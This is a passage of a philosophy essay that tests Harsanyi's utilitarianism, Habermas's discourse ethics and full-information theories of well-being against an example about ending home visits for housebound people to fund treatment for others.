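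### The home visits in numbers

If each of the 100 loses 2 and each of the 20 gains 12, the average change is (−200 + 240)/120, or +0.33, and the judge ends the visits. Suppose the tea, the reason to get dressed and the other things nobody has mentioned are worth one more unit to each of the 100. Each of them then loses 3, the average change is (−300 + 240)/120, or −0.5, and the judge keeps the visits.

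The verdict changes when the loss passes 2.4. On the scale we gave the man, losing 3 instead of 2 means he would accept the operation at 37 per cent instead of 38. Nobody can judge that to the nearest percentage point, and a man who thinks the visits are for his blood pressure would be answering about the wrong thing. The 20 might also have understated how bad waiting is. If treatment would really give them 15 each, a loss of 3 for each of the 100 only brings the sum to zero.

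None of this refutes the formula, which gives the answer the theory requires if the numbers are right. But the formula takes the numbers as given. Hare's archangel knows them by definition, and Harsanyi's judge needs them before she can calculate. The principle of acceptance offers some protection, because it forbids the manager to substitute his own dislike of visitors for the man's preference. But it doesn't settle whether that preference is what the man tells the service, in which case the tea doesn't count, or what he would feel on the first Tuesday that nobody came.

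### Comparing one person with another

Many economists thought it meaningless to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of comparable utilities had not survived their criticism. But he thought people make such comparisons all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which we would naturally give to the friend who would enjoy it most.

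A utilitarian needs to compare people's gains and losses, but not to know who is better off overall. Harsanyi treated differences in taste as effects of differences in genes, education and experience. If we list these causes for each person along with their circumstances, a single function, which he called an extended utility function, gives the utility of any position to anyone. The function is the same for everybody because whatever makes people different is already on the list.

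Nobody knows what the function is. Harsanyi admitted that each of us can only use a personal estimate of it, and that we will make significant errors, particularly about people whose cultural and social background differs greatly from ours. He replied that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless, which seems right. He thought critics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty for "the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life". His example of a hard case was a group of people who claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art. He could not tell whether they really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves, but he thought few public decisions depend on such cases.

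A cup of tea is an ordinary pleasure, but a manager who knows nothing of the man's history will record it only as a hot drink. Even a small error like this could reverse his verdict. If one unit on the scale of the 100 is really worth 1.25 units on the scale of the 20, a loss of 2 each counts as 250, which outweighs the gain of 240. Two judges who accept everyone's preferences but estimate the function differently can therefore reach opposite verdicts, as two of Firth's observers could.

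### What the units measure

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised an objection that would remain even if everyone's utility were on one scale. Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose between gambles, but the older utilitarians wanted to add up how well people's lives go. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarises the objection by saying that the theory behind Harsanyi's numbers is ordinal, so it only ranks prospects, while Harsanyi's conclusion requires amounts of well-being. Sen judged the equal-chance argument to be "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018).

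Suppose people are cautious about their own well-being, so that the utility we infer from their gambles is the square root of it. (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same function as an illustration.) Each of the 100 has a utility of 20 now and would have 18 without the visits, while each of the 20 would go from 4 to 16. These are the same losses of 2 and gains of 12, so Harsanyi's sum is still higher without the visits. But the well-being of each of the 100 would fall from 400 to 324, and that of each of the 20 would rise from 16 to 256. The total loss would be 7,600 and the total gain 4,800, so somebody adding up well-being would keep the visits. Harsanyi's method gives the gains of the 20 more weight because they start out much worse off, which is defensible but isn't classical utilitarianism.

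Harsanyi never accepted the distinction. He accused Sen of using Harsanyi's utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them a measure of welfare, which he considered camouflage. Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning, much as "twice the size" can mean twice the height of a box or twice its volume. Harsanyi chose one way to make it exact, and she thinks Sen has no other definite quantity in mind that Harsanyi's sum leaves out. She accepts that without a standard for comparing different people's well-being, Harsanyi's theorems support only a weighted sum, in which some people's utilities might count for more than others'.

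Greaves may well be right about the word, but the health service would still have to pick a measure. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state would be as good as a year in a better one, and the answers may not give the same spacing as answers to a question about risky operations. In the square-root example, whether 100 people keep their visits depends on which measure the service picks.

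### Separate persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had already objected to a sympathetic spectator who takes on everyone's desires as if they were her own. A person can reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain next year because he will enjoy the gain himself. Rawls argued that the spectator, by applying the same reasoning to a whole society, merges separate persons into one. The home-visits sum comes out 40 units ahead, but nobody receives those 40 units. The man with the tea loses his guest, and somebody else's treatment does not compensate him.

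The objection fits Hare closely, since he set out to turn conflicts between persons into conflicts within one person. It fits Harsanyi less well, because his judge will be only one of the 120 and knows that whoever she turns out to be will have to live with the result. But she accepts the risk of losing the visits because she has one chance in six of getting the treatment. The real man never had that chance, so he isn't compensated by the fact that the gamble would have been reasonable for her.

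A utilitarian can reply that the argument for adding up utilities doesn't need the spectator. In 1955 Harsanyi gave a second argument, the social-aggregation theorem. It assumes that moral evaluation follows expected utility theory, as each person's own evaluation does, and that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. From these assumptions Harsanyi derived that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. He called the second assumption the "individualism postulate" because it excludes any interests of a state beyond those of its members.

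This answers the charge that utilitarians must imagine society as one big person, but the theorem still requires society to take risks as a single rational chooser would. Sen and others questioned this requirement, and in 1975 Harsanyi answered that when we act for other people we should follow "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) objects that his condition does the opposite, because it forbids society to be more cautious for people than they are for themselves. A manager might reasonably think he should be more careful with someone's only weekly visit than that person would be.

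The utilitarian can also give a simpler reply, that the 20 are separate persons too. If the service keeps the visits, each of them goes without a gain of 12 so that others can avoid a loss of 2 or 3, and nobody compensates them either. Any decision will leave somebody worse off than they might have been, and adding gains and losses is at least a way of counting everyone.

This is a strong reply, and it shows that the separateness of persons is not in itself a reason to keep the visits. We could respect that separateness by comparing people's claims one at a time and never combining them. The strongest claim here belongs to someone waiting for treatment, and it would win whether the visits were worth 2 or 3, as it did when Hare extended a single preference. The 100 would do worse under that rule than under Harsanyi's, which at least adds up their small losses. Rawls's complaint has more force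 as a demand for justification. The man with the tea could ask why he should accept his loss, and "the total is higher" would be a reason only for someone who receives the total.

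## The impartial participant in discourse ethics

Habermas built a moral theory around that kind of demand. In discourse ethics, a rule that deprives the man with the tea of his visitor needs a reason he could accept after hearing from the people waiting for treatment. A higher total could be that reason, but somebody would have to convince him that it should count.

The theory starts from the purpose of morality, which Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, describes as protecting creatures who are vulnerable in an unusual way. People become individuals only by growing up among others, and their sense of who they are continues to depend on how others treat them. A morality therefore has to protect both each person's dignity and the relationships in which people recognise one another, tasks he calls justice and solidarity. The man can be a host only if someone comes and accepts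 the cup, so a service that ends the visits takes away a relationship as well as a benefit.

### The case against the neutral observer

In *Justification and Application*, Habermas argued against the neutral observer. He held that impartiality means giving each person's needs their due as that person understands them. An observer stands outside the situation and judges it by his own understanding of the world, so he lacks "hermeneutic access to an intersubjectively shared moral world". That is, he can't properly interpret the rules and relationships that the participants share, because he isn't one of them.

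Suppose an inspector from another region watches one of the visits. Where he works, staff may not accept anything from the people they look after, so when he sees the care worker drink the tea, he notes a minor breach of the rules. He has nothing to gain, dislikes nobody, and has seen everything that happened. He misunderstands what the tea means, and would do so even if he were perfectly disinterested.

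It might seem to follow that nobody can be impartial, since the man and the patients also judge by their own understanding. Habermas's answer is that people become impartial by widening the participant's perspective, without leaving it. Each explains how things look from where he stands, hears how they look to the others, and revises his view until it can take theirs in. Okshevsky (2004), in *On the Epistemic Grounds of Moral Discourse and Moral Education*, quotes Habermas's phrase for this, "checking and reciprocally reversing interpretive perspectives". The inspector could do it too, by asking about the tea, but then he would have begun to take part. (An observer theorist would say that he had merely collected better evidence.)

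The argument depends on Habermas's claim that an observer can describe the objective world, but that the social world of rules and relationships is "accessible only from the participant's perspective", because its members' beliefs and practices partly make it what it is. Without that claim, the inspector's mistake would be ordinary ignorance, and a longer briefing would correct it.

### Role taking, alone and together

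Habermas took the idea of exchanging perspectives from the American philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead. Mead's procedure, ideal role taking, requires anyone making a moral judgment to put herself in the position of everyone a plan or rule would affect. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist known for his theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, used ideal role taking to describe reasoning at the highest stage and compared the procedure to musical chairs. On his account, a claim is just if the person making it would still uphold it in everyone else's place. Habermas reworked Kohlberg's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he saw moral maturity as a growing ability to combine the perspectives that go with the personal pronouns, so that a person can relate what "I" want to what "you" want and to how the matter looks to "them".

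Hare's archangel and Harsanyi's judge also take everyone's place, but each does it alone, and Habermas objects to that. He reads Kant as assuming that each of us could imagine being in other people's situations. That was reasonable while people led fairly similar lives. When their ways of life differ greatly, each person projects his own attitudes onto the other's situation. The manager who imagines being housebound and hates the visits, and a care worker who imagines the same life and dreads losing them, have both done their role taking in good faith. They could still end up with incompatible pictures of the same man and no way to tell which of them was wrong.

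If they do it together, the man can tell the manager what the visits are like, and he has to listen when a patient corrects his idea of what waiting is like. Habermas describes practical discourse as turning Mead's private exercise into a public one that everyone carries out at the same time. He thinks it also makes Rawls's thought experiment unnecessary. Participants in a discourse know who they are, but they can't simply favour themselves, because they have to give reasons that the others can accept.

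In discourse ethics, agreement depends on each participant having the right to say yes or no and getting beyond a self-centred view. People who cannot refuse have not really agreed, even if they all vote in favour.

### The two principles

Habermas states the standard in two principles. The discourse principle, (D), restricts valid norms to those "that could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". Under the universalization principle, (U), a moral norm is valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

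"Acceptance" in (D) means agreement that people reach because the reasons convince them. Habermas contrasts this with a contract that each person makes for his own advantage. If the service paid the 100 to give up their visits and they all signed, that would be a contract. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, gives another example in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, edited by Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990). Members of a mafia agree on rules so that nobody disturbs the drugs trade. All the members consent, but each may break the rules when that benefits him, and the agreement leaves out the people whom the trade harms, who are also among "all concerned".

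(D) is better at ruling norms out than at finding valid ones, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* points out. Habermas first presented it as a principle of morality and later extended it to every rule about how people should treat one another, including laws. (U) is the version for morality.

(U) requires participants to consider "foreseeable consequences and side effects", but not to add them up as a utilitarian would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the phrase keeps the test to something people can actually do. Participants consider what they can anticipate about typical situations, and they don't need to be omniscient like Firth's observer. "General observance" means that they ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule. Here the rule might allow a service to replace visits with sensors whenever the savings would do more good elsewhere. One town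 could do this without much harm, but if every service in the country did it, some housebound people might see nobody from one month to the next.

The 1988 wording mentions only interests. Habermas added "value-orientations" so that participants would not disregard how particular people and groups see themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, values are relevant because they shape how people interpret their interests, even though values vary between communities and a moral norm has to bind everyone. A man who grew up believing that a guest must have something to drink will see an interest in the visits that someone who prizes privacy would not see.

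For 120 people to accept a rule jointly, it isn't enough for each to consent separately. Participants have to look at the rule from everyone's position, which Habermas thinks requires both empathy and "interpretive intervention" in people's understanding of themselves. They must be willing to revise how they describe their own needs and other people's. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance required his judge to take the man's preferences as they are. In a practical discourse, someone may question whether he describes them correctly when he says the visits are for his blood pressure. He doesn't have final authority over what he needs, but the others can't simply overrule him, because they need his agreement.

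The ban on coercion covers internal pressures as well as threats and bribes. A man who depends on the service may say yes because he doesn't want to annoy the people who look after him, and his agreement would not count.

### From arguing to (U)

Habermas knew that (U) might look like a local preference. He wrote in 1988 that its defenders must show it is more than "the prejudices of the adult, white, well-educated, western male of today", and called this the hardest part of the theory. His argument, as he set it out ten years later, begins with people who have lost their shared moral beliefs but still want to settle their conflicts by reasoning, without fighting or haggling. They try to agree on what a good life is, and fail. The one thing they still have in common is that they are arguing with one another. So he asks what anyone who argues has to assume, and picks out four assumptions as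 the most important:

- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everybody has an equal chance to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
- Nobody is under coercion, so people say yes or no only because of the reasons.

No real discussion fully meets these conditions, and nobody could prove that one had. But we still rely on them, and we notice when they aren't met. If the service reports that the 100 agreed to the sensors, and we then learn that it held the meeting up two flights of stairs, we stop treating the agreement as a sign that the plan is fair.

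According to Habermas and Apel, anyone who argues that these assumptions are optional commits a performative self-contradiction. Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* defines this as a conflict between what a speaker claims and what must be true for him to count as claiming it. The standard example is a person who asserts that he doesn't exist. Apel's more ambitious example is a person who asserts as true that he need not recognise all possible participants in argument as having equal rights. This is less obviously contradictory, since plenty of people have said something like it and been understood. Apel thinks that calling a statement true means claiming that it would survive anybody's objections, so the speaker has already granted everybody the right to object. That seems right about objections, but it's harder to see how the speaker has committed himself to any further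 equality.

Apel makes a stronger claim for such arguments than Habermas does. Sceptics say that an ultimate justification must go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at a dogma. In Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel answers that this is true only if justifying something means deriving it from something else. On Kettner's account of Apel's view, a claim has a final justification if nobody can argue against it without a performative self-contradiction or prove it deductively without begging the question. The circularity that sceptics object to is then a sign that every argument relies on the claim. Habermas, by contrast, treats his four assumptions as a fallible description of what competent speakers already know how to do.

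To get from the assumptions to (U), Habermas adds a modest idea of what it is to justify a norm. The derivation then goes roughly as follows:

1. To justify a norm is to give reasons for it that could convince all concerned, as (D) requires.
2. If the discussion is open to them all and they have an equal say, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can decide the outcome.
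3. If there is no deception or coercion, nothing except reasons can decide it.
4. So a justified norm is one whose effects on each person all of them could accept, jointly and freely. This is (U).

### Whether (U) follows

The first version of the derivation failed because Habermas's idea of justification was so strong that it already contained the conclusion that justified norms need everyone's assent. He admitted in a footnote that this begged the question. He then weakened the idea and presented (U) more cautiously, as a hypothesis about the principle behind moral norms. People could test it by checking whether it selected norms they recognised as moral, such as human rights. He added that it would need support from an account of how modern societies developed.

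The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly more optimistic account, suggesting that a deduction of (U) probably needs three premises: (D), an account of what makes a norm unconditional, and an account of what arguing involves. A moral norm binds people in general and so affects how each of them can pursue their interests, which would explain why (U) requires attention to every individual. But (D) already contains most of what an observer theorist disputes, so the derivation gives her little reason to give up her own standard.

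Step 2 also looks weak, because equal rights to speak don't guarantee that the reasons people find convincing will weigh everyone's interests equally in any particular sense. The four conditions allow Harsanyi to join the discussion and persuade all 120 that the higher total should win. If he did so fairly, the utilitarian rule would satisfy (U). Habermas could accept this, since he wants the participants to decide, but it means (U) excludes less than it first appears to.

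Another objection is that the duties people have in a discussion need not hold outside it. The manager may have to let the man speak freely while they argue, because otherwise it isn't an argument, but it doesn't follow that he must respect the man's freedom anywhere else. Okshevsky shows that Habermas concedes that the rules of argument bind people only as arguers and don't become moral duties outside the argument. Habermas uses the same point to answer the charge that he hides moral assumptions in his premises. On his view, the rules of argument only govern how norms are tested, and moral duties come from the norms that pass.

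That reply still doesn't address a manager who never asks whether his plan is justified. Apel thinks that anyone who seriously asks what binds us has already begun to argue, and that disputed claims can be justified only by argument. This works against a philosophical sceptic, who does ask the question, but not against the manager, though he would presumably ignore an ideal observer as well.

Kettner reports that Apel accepts (U) as a useful guide but denies that it can be the basic principle of discourse ethics, because it would be unobjectionable only in a world where people normally settled their moral disputes by discussion. In *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, Apel discusses politicians negotiating over disarmament. Each may sincerely accept the ethics of discourse, but none can be sure that the others do, and each is responsible for other people's safety. The 100 would be in a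 similar position if they argued openly and in good faith while the manager had already signed the contract for the sensors. Apel therefore thinks that discourse ethics also needs an account of how to act responsibly towards people who are still bargaining.

### Discovering a rule and making one

If (U) tests whether a rule is right, we can still ask what makes it right. Habermas thinks moral rightness resembles truth in that a norm is either valid or not, and people can be mistaken about it and learn. But rightness differs from truth in the role that agreement plays. When we agree that a man fell at ten past four, our agreement at best indicates that the statement is true, because the fall makes it true. When people agree on a norm under the proper conditions, Habermas thinks their agreement itself helps to make the norm valid, so they partly discover the rule and partly make it, as legislators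 do.

He once had a consensus theory of truth as well, but gave it up because a statement can have everyone's well-argued support and still be false. He kept the connection between consensus and rightness. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that "ideally warranted assertability is what we mean by moral validity", so a norm is valid if people could justify it under ideal conditions. Actual agreement is not enough, because the 100 and the 20 might all accept a plan and later find that they had overlooked something that made it wrong from the start.

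Some interpreters think Habermas is a moral realist without admitting it. If participants accept a rule because it is equally good for each of them, then that fact seems to make the rule right, and their agreement only detects this. Habermas rejects this reading. He thinks that what is good for people isn't fully settled before they talk, because they interpret their needs in a public language and may change the interpretation when others question it.

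This is plausible for only part of what is at stake in the home visits. The man would feel the loss on the first Tuesday that nobody came, whatever he or anyone else had said about it. But discussion might settle whether the loss is the sort that other people should pay to prevent, or just the end of something he happened to enjoy.

### The home visits in a practical discourse

Suppose for now that the 120, the care workers and the manager can all meet to discuss the plan. They need a rule to discuss, so the manager proposes that the service may replace visits with sensors whenever the savings would pay for treating people in greater need.

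A woman on the waiting list asks the man with the tea why she should go without treatment so that he can keep his visitor. He says that the visits are for his blood pressure. The manager points out that a machine could measure it every day. The man's reason no longer holds, but he still objects, and now he has to work out why, which he has never had to do for a questionnaire. Then another woman says that she gets dressed on Tuesdays because somebody is coming. He recognises something in this and starts to talk about the tea.

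At first this is only a fact about him, and "I like having a guest" gives the waiting woman no reason to accept staying ill. He has to turn it into a reason she could also give in his place, for example that nobody should spend their whole life being helped without ever offering anything. She may accept that, but she may also reply that she used to have people round every Sunday, that she is now in too much pain to do so, and that treatment would give her back exactly what he is afraid of losing. He has to consider that too, and it may well move him more than the total did.

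They might agree on another rule that lets the service move money to more urgent needs as long as everyone who depends on it still has some regular company. The sensors would take the measurements, and somebody would still call, perhaps once a fortnight and without the form. At first, fewer than 20 people would get treatment. The manager had compared only two plans, and the participants found this one because each had to answer the others.

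It could easily go worse. The man may say nothing, since an equal right to speak doesn't make people equally good at speaking, and a fluent patient might persuade everyone to accept a bad rule. They may also fail to agree. If even one of the 120 has a good reason to refuse the manager's rule, it isn't valid under (U). But the rule that keeps the existing visits needs everyone's acceptance too, so both rules might fail, much as Firth's formula gives no verdict when ideal observers disagree.

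Habermas might add that the choice between weekly and fortnightly visits is hardly a moral question. Where only particular interests conflict, he thinks a compromise is enough if the procedure for reaching it is fair, and that discourse ethics should examine that procedure. Few norms could pass (U) in any case. He separates moral questions from ethical ones, which concern how a person or community wants to live, and a town's idea of what it owes its housebound people might belong with the ethical ones. This is not much help to a health service that has to decide by April. Habermas is open about this limit. He thinks moral theory can explain the moral point of view, but the people involved have to find the answers themselves.

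### Applying the rule

The rule about regular company doesn't determine who needs a visitor from the service. Two of the 100 have a daughter next door, but one of the daughters never calls. Habermas accepts that no norm contains the rules for its own application, and that justifying norms in general terms leaves a good deal out. Feminist critics had made the related complaint that (U) excludes the particular people and circumstances that matter when we care for someone.

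His answer came from the legal theorist Klaus Günther, who distinguished discourses of justification from discourses of application. In a discourse of justification, people ask whether a norm is acceptable as a general rule, with typical cases in mind. In a discourse of application, they assume that the general norms are valid and ask which one fits the case in front of them. "Treat the most urgent need first" and "leave nobody who depends on you without company" might both pass (U), but they conflict when there is one care worker with one free hour. To decide between them, participants describe the situation as completely as they can and consider every norm that might apply. Details that were irrelevant to justifying the rule can now matter, such as unopened post on a woman's doormat, which may mean that she can no longer see to read it.

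An Aristotelian would say that applying norms to particular cases takes good judgment, which people acquire by living in a particular community. Habermas resists this view because such judgment could bring back the local bias that (U) was designed to remove. He thinks application has its own impartial principles, such as considering all relevant aspects of a case and keeping the means in proportion to the end.

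The two kinds of discourse also correct each other. If the rule about company keeps producing odd results for people who would rather be left alone, participants can revise it. Application involves fewer people, usually those directly concerned, and even they can't always take part, as when someone in a coma needs treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for many moral decisions, perhaps most, we can achieve only a partial justification, which has not convinced everybody but which nobody has decisively refuted.

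This brings the particular case back in, but it relies on a full description of that case, and Firth and Brandt had already found it difficult to say which facts are relevant without knowing the verdict. Discourse ethics leaves that to the participants, who consider a fact only if one of them mentions it, so the post plays no part if the care worker never mentions it.

### What the observer theorist can say

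Habermas's neutral observer judges by his own understanding of the world, as the inspector did when he saw a breach of the rules. A defender of the ideal observer can reply that Firth's omnipercipient observer does not, because she knows how the man understands the tea and how the patient understands waiting. If we let her imagine experiences from the inside as well as picture events, she also knows what the tea and the waiting are like for them, and so has hermeneutic access to the participants' world. Habermas gives a good reason to distrust inspectors and managers who think they already understand what they see, but defenders of the ideal observer can share that distrust.

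I think the reply succeeds against the argument about access, at least until someone shows that no observer could have this understanding without taking part.

 Habermas's premise is true of real people, and he would need a further argument to extend it to every possible judge.

Habermas's account of rightness gives him a stronger argument against the ideal observer. Suppose that the observer understands all 120 people perfectly and can foresee every discussion they might have, including the one that ends with the rule about regular company. If she approves of that rule because they would agree to it, their agreement makes it right and she only reports it. If she judges for reasons of her own, she may prefer the manager's plan to a rule that everyone affected would have accepted under fair conditions. Her defender then has to explain why her reaction should prevail over theirs. The defender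 could say that the 120 still have stakes in the outcome and know less than the observer does. Habermas would answer that they have to live under the rule, and that they can't be its authors if somebody else's approval makes it right.

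## Can one mind know what many lives are like?

That defence assumed that one mind could know from the inside what the tea means to one man and what waiting means to a patient. Firth called this ability omnipercipience, but giving it a name doesn't show that anyone could have it. Philosophers have examined the question most closely in a simpler case, where the judge is one person who has to know only lives she could lead herself.

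### The fully informed adviser

People often want things that turn out to do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also have no desire for something they would love, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. So if a person's good depends on her desires, it can't simply depend on the ones she has now. Full-information accounts hold that it depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were like.

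Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options decide which was better. Sidgwick added that the person choosing should have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what she would get. Harsanyi and Hare accepted some version of this, so the preferences that their judges add up already depend on it.

Loeb (1995) counts Brandt and Peter Railton among the most thoughtful defenders of the approach. In 1979 Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts and finds out which of her desires survive. Railton, in 1986, asked a slightly different question. Take the woman whose post lies unopened because she can no longer see to read it. A fully informed version of her wouldn't want anyone to read her the letters, since she would know what was in them. But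 it would plainly be good for the actual woman if someone did. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want for the actual self, in her actual situation:

x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want x.

Here A+ is A with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and without any errors of reasoning. She is an adviser who is entirely on A's side.

The change solves the problem of the letters, but it also restricts the adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can't want A to want something that it would be irrational for A to want. The adviser can therefore reasonably want for A only what the information she could reliably convey to A would support. If she learned the value of a life only by living it, she may be unable to give A advice that depends on that knowledge.

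### Telling her about each life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how the adviser could learn about the lives she has to compare, and concluded that the whole approach was unworkable. The essayist Gwern reconstructs his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. The adviser either lives those lives or she doesn't. If she doesn't, she has to rely on descriptions, and Sobel objects that an experience may reveal something that no description contains.

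The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Most people think that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue that some facts aren't physical. He later gave up that conclusion, but Sobel's argument doesn't depend on it. Some philosophers say that Mary gains only an ability to imagine and recognise red, and no new fact. Even if they are right, she lacked something in the room that a person comparing lives would want.

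L. A. Paul applied a similar idea to major decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person what she couldn't have learned without them, and some also change what she cares about. Having a child can do both. She can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and she may judge it by different standards afterwards. Paul thinks this rules out the usual way of choosing rationally, in which a person imagines each outcome and asks how much she would value it.

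Becoming housebound is probably an experience of this kind. The manager can't learn from the file what it is like, and if he became housebound himself, he might come to care less about walking and more about who came to the door.

### Having her live them

Suppose, then, that the adviser lives each life herself, one after another, and remembers them all. In 2009 Sobel recalled the example he had used against this idea, comparing all one's possible first kisses. After several of them, the adviser can't experience the next one as somebody who has never been kissed. If her memories make no difference to how she lives the next life, it is hard to see in what sense she still has them. If they do make a difference, she learns what it is like to live a different life from the one she was supposed to assess.

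The same problem arises with the home visits. The man with the tea thinks his visitor has come about his blood pressure, and he may enjoy being the host partly because nobody has arranged it for his benefit. An adviser who took his place while remembering a life in which nobody came on Tuesdays would know exactly what the visit was doing for her. She might make the tea with more gratitude than he does, or with some dread, but she wouldn't experience making it as he does.

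An ideal adviser might still know what another person's ordinary days are like, even if she can't experience them as innocently as he does. A woman of fifty can't have another first kiss, but she may remember hers very well, and people can remember what it was like not to know something they have since found out. We could give the adviser a perfect memory. However, she would have only one innocent experience to remember, from the life she happened to live first.

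An adviser with amnesia would avoid this. She forgets every earlier life before she begins the next, so she experiences each as the ordinary person living it would, and at the end she recovers all the memories and compares them. But Sobel asks why her judgment at that moment should have authority. She might have finished a quiet religious life thinking a life of travel shallow, and finished a life of travel thinking the religious one wasted. Both opinions were her own, and she formed each when she had just lived one of the two lives.

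Gwern lists two replies to this. The first is that the adviser could weigh her earlier judgments against one another, but nobody has specified a rule for weighing them. The second is that her judgments might never differ, because a fully informed agent would agree with itself at every stage. This assumes what the defender of full information was supposed to show.

Sobel also wondered whether the difficulty of the choice might drive the adviser mad, or whether she might find the actual person so pathetic that she wished him dead. More generally, he wrote that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The tea example fits this claim quite well. One guest a week matters a great deal to a man who has only one, but it isn't obvious how much it would matter to someone who remembered a thousand dinner parties.

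### Whether she is still the same person

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that a fully informed adviser might still have no authority over the person she advises. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, illustrates Rosati's reasoning with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the actual woman has none, her adviser's wish that she would stop may not matter to her, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order it merely because an imaginary version of herself loves it. Rosati thinks that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and full information may turn her into someone who cares about other things.

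Loeb saw a similar conflict in full-information theories. They appeal to us partly because they tie a person's good to her own motives, and partly because someone who knows more seems better placed to judge. He argued that no single theory can accommodate both ideas. As the adviser learns more, it becomes less certain that her motives are still those of the person she advises.

Rosati then argued that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither flavour changes the person who eats it. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. She would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like"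 that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Harsanyi's judge had a similar problem in comparing the man with the patient. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who follows Sidgwick in thinking that such comparisons are as much of a problem within one person's life as between people. If two of the woman's possible selves care about different things, the adviser needs a way to weigh those things against each other, which full information about each self doesn't provide.

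David Velleman had raised another difficulty for Brandt in 1988. The same facts can move a person differently depending on the order in which she learns them and the form they take, such as a story or a table of figures. Requiring her to be fully informed doesn't specify the order or form, so it may not determine what she would want.

Stephen Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) contains a case that illustrates the difficulty, although he uses it for a different purpose. Jackie thinks her life is a great success and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and calls the woman's life pitiable. That afternoon she comes home and learns the truth. She may now decide that her own life isn't pitiable, because it also contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. The same person would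 then have reached different verdicts on the same main facts. Campbell asks, without claiming to know, whether her verdict on the woman in the film was hasty or impartial, and whether her verdict on her own life is self-protective or more sensitive to the whole situation.

### How perfect the judge has to be

Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake. By that standard, he says, we would have to reject every moral theory, since we can always invent a situation in which somebody who follows it goes wrong. If we allow the adviser some mistakes, it matters less that her memories of earlier lives slightly affect how she experiences a later one, or that she sometimes contradicts herself.

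One of his readers defended our ability to judge lives with an example. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, nobody needs amnesia to say whose day was better. Another reader answered that solving an easy case doesn't show that we can solve them all. Both are right. Sobel's objections don't affect a great many comparisons, but choosing between a weekly visitor for one person and treatment for another is harder than comparing Alice's day with Bob's. That choice depended on whether a loss was worth 2 units or 3, and we would expect a judge who is good but not perfect to make an error of that size.

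Some lives may also have no exact ranking. A third reader compared "better for her" with "bald", a word that is useful despite borderline cases. If some of a woman's informed selves would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better. Carson said much the same about moral questions on which ideal observers would disagree. This keeps the theory from contradicting itself, but it leaves fewer questions with an answer as Rosati and Velleman add reasons for informed selves to disagree.

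Several defenders require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about an option. If it meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Murphy likewise suggests that a more modest condition could avoid Rosati's and Sobel's objections. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's complaint that the account ties a person to her present motives. He counts the ideals she already holds among those motives, including ideals that conflict with her other desires. An unkind woman who wishes she were kinder then has a reason of her own to listen to an adviser with more empathy.

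Campbell gives his adviser the narrower job of rating how satisfying each life is from the inside. She compares the lives two at a time, and uses a points system if some tie or her preferences form a cycle. The narrower job partly answers the charge that she would have no personality from which to choose, because she only needs to recognise satisfaction. But the satisfaction she measures is then there before she judges it, so we could drop her from the theory and talk about satisfaction directly.

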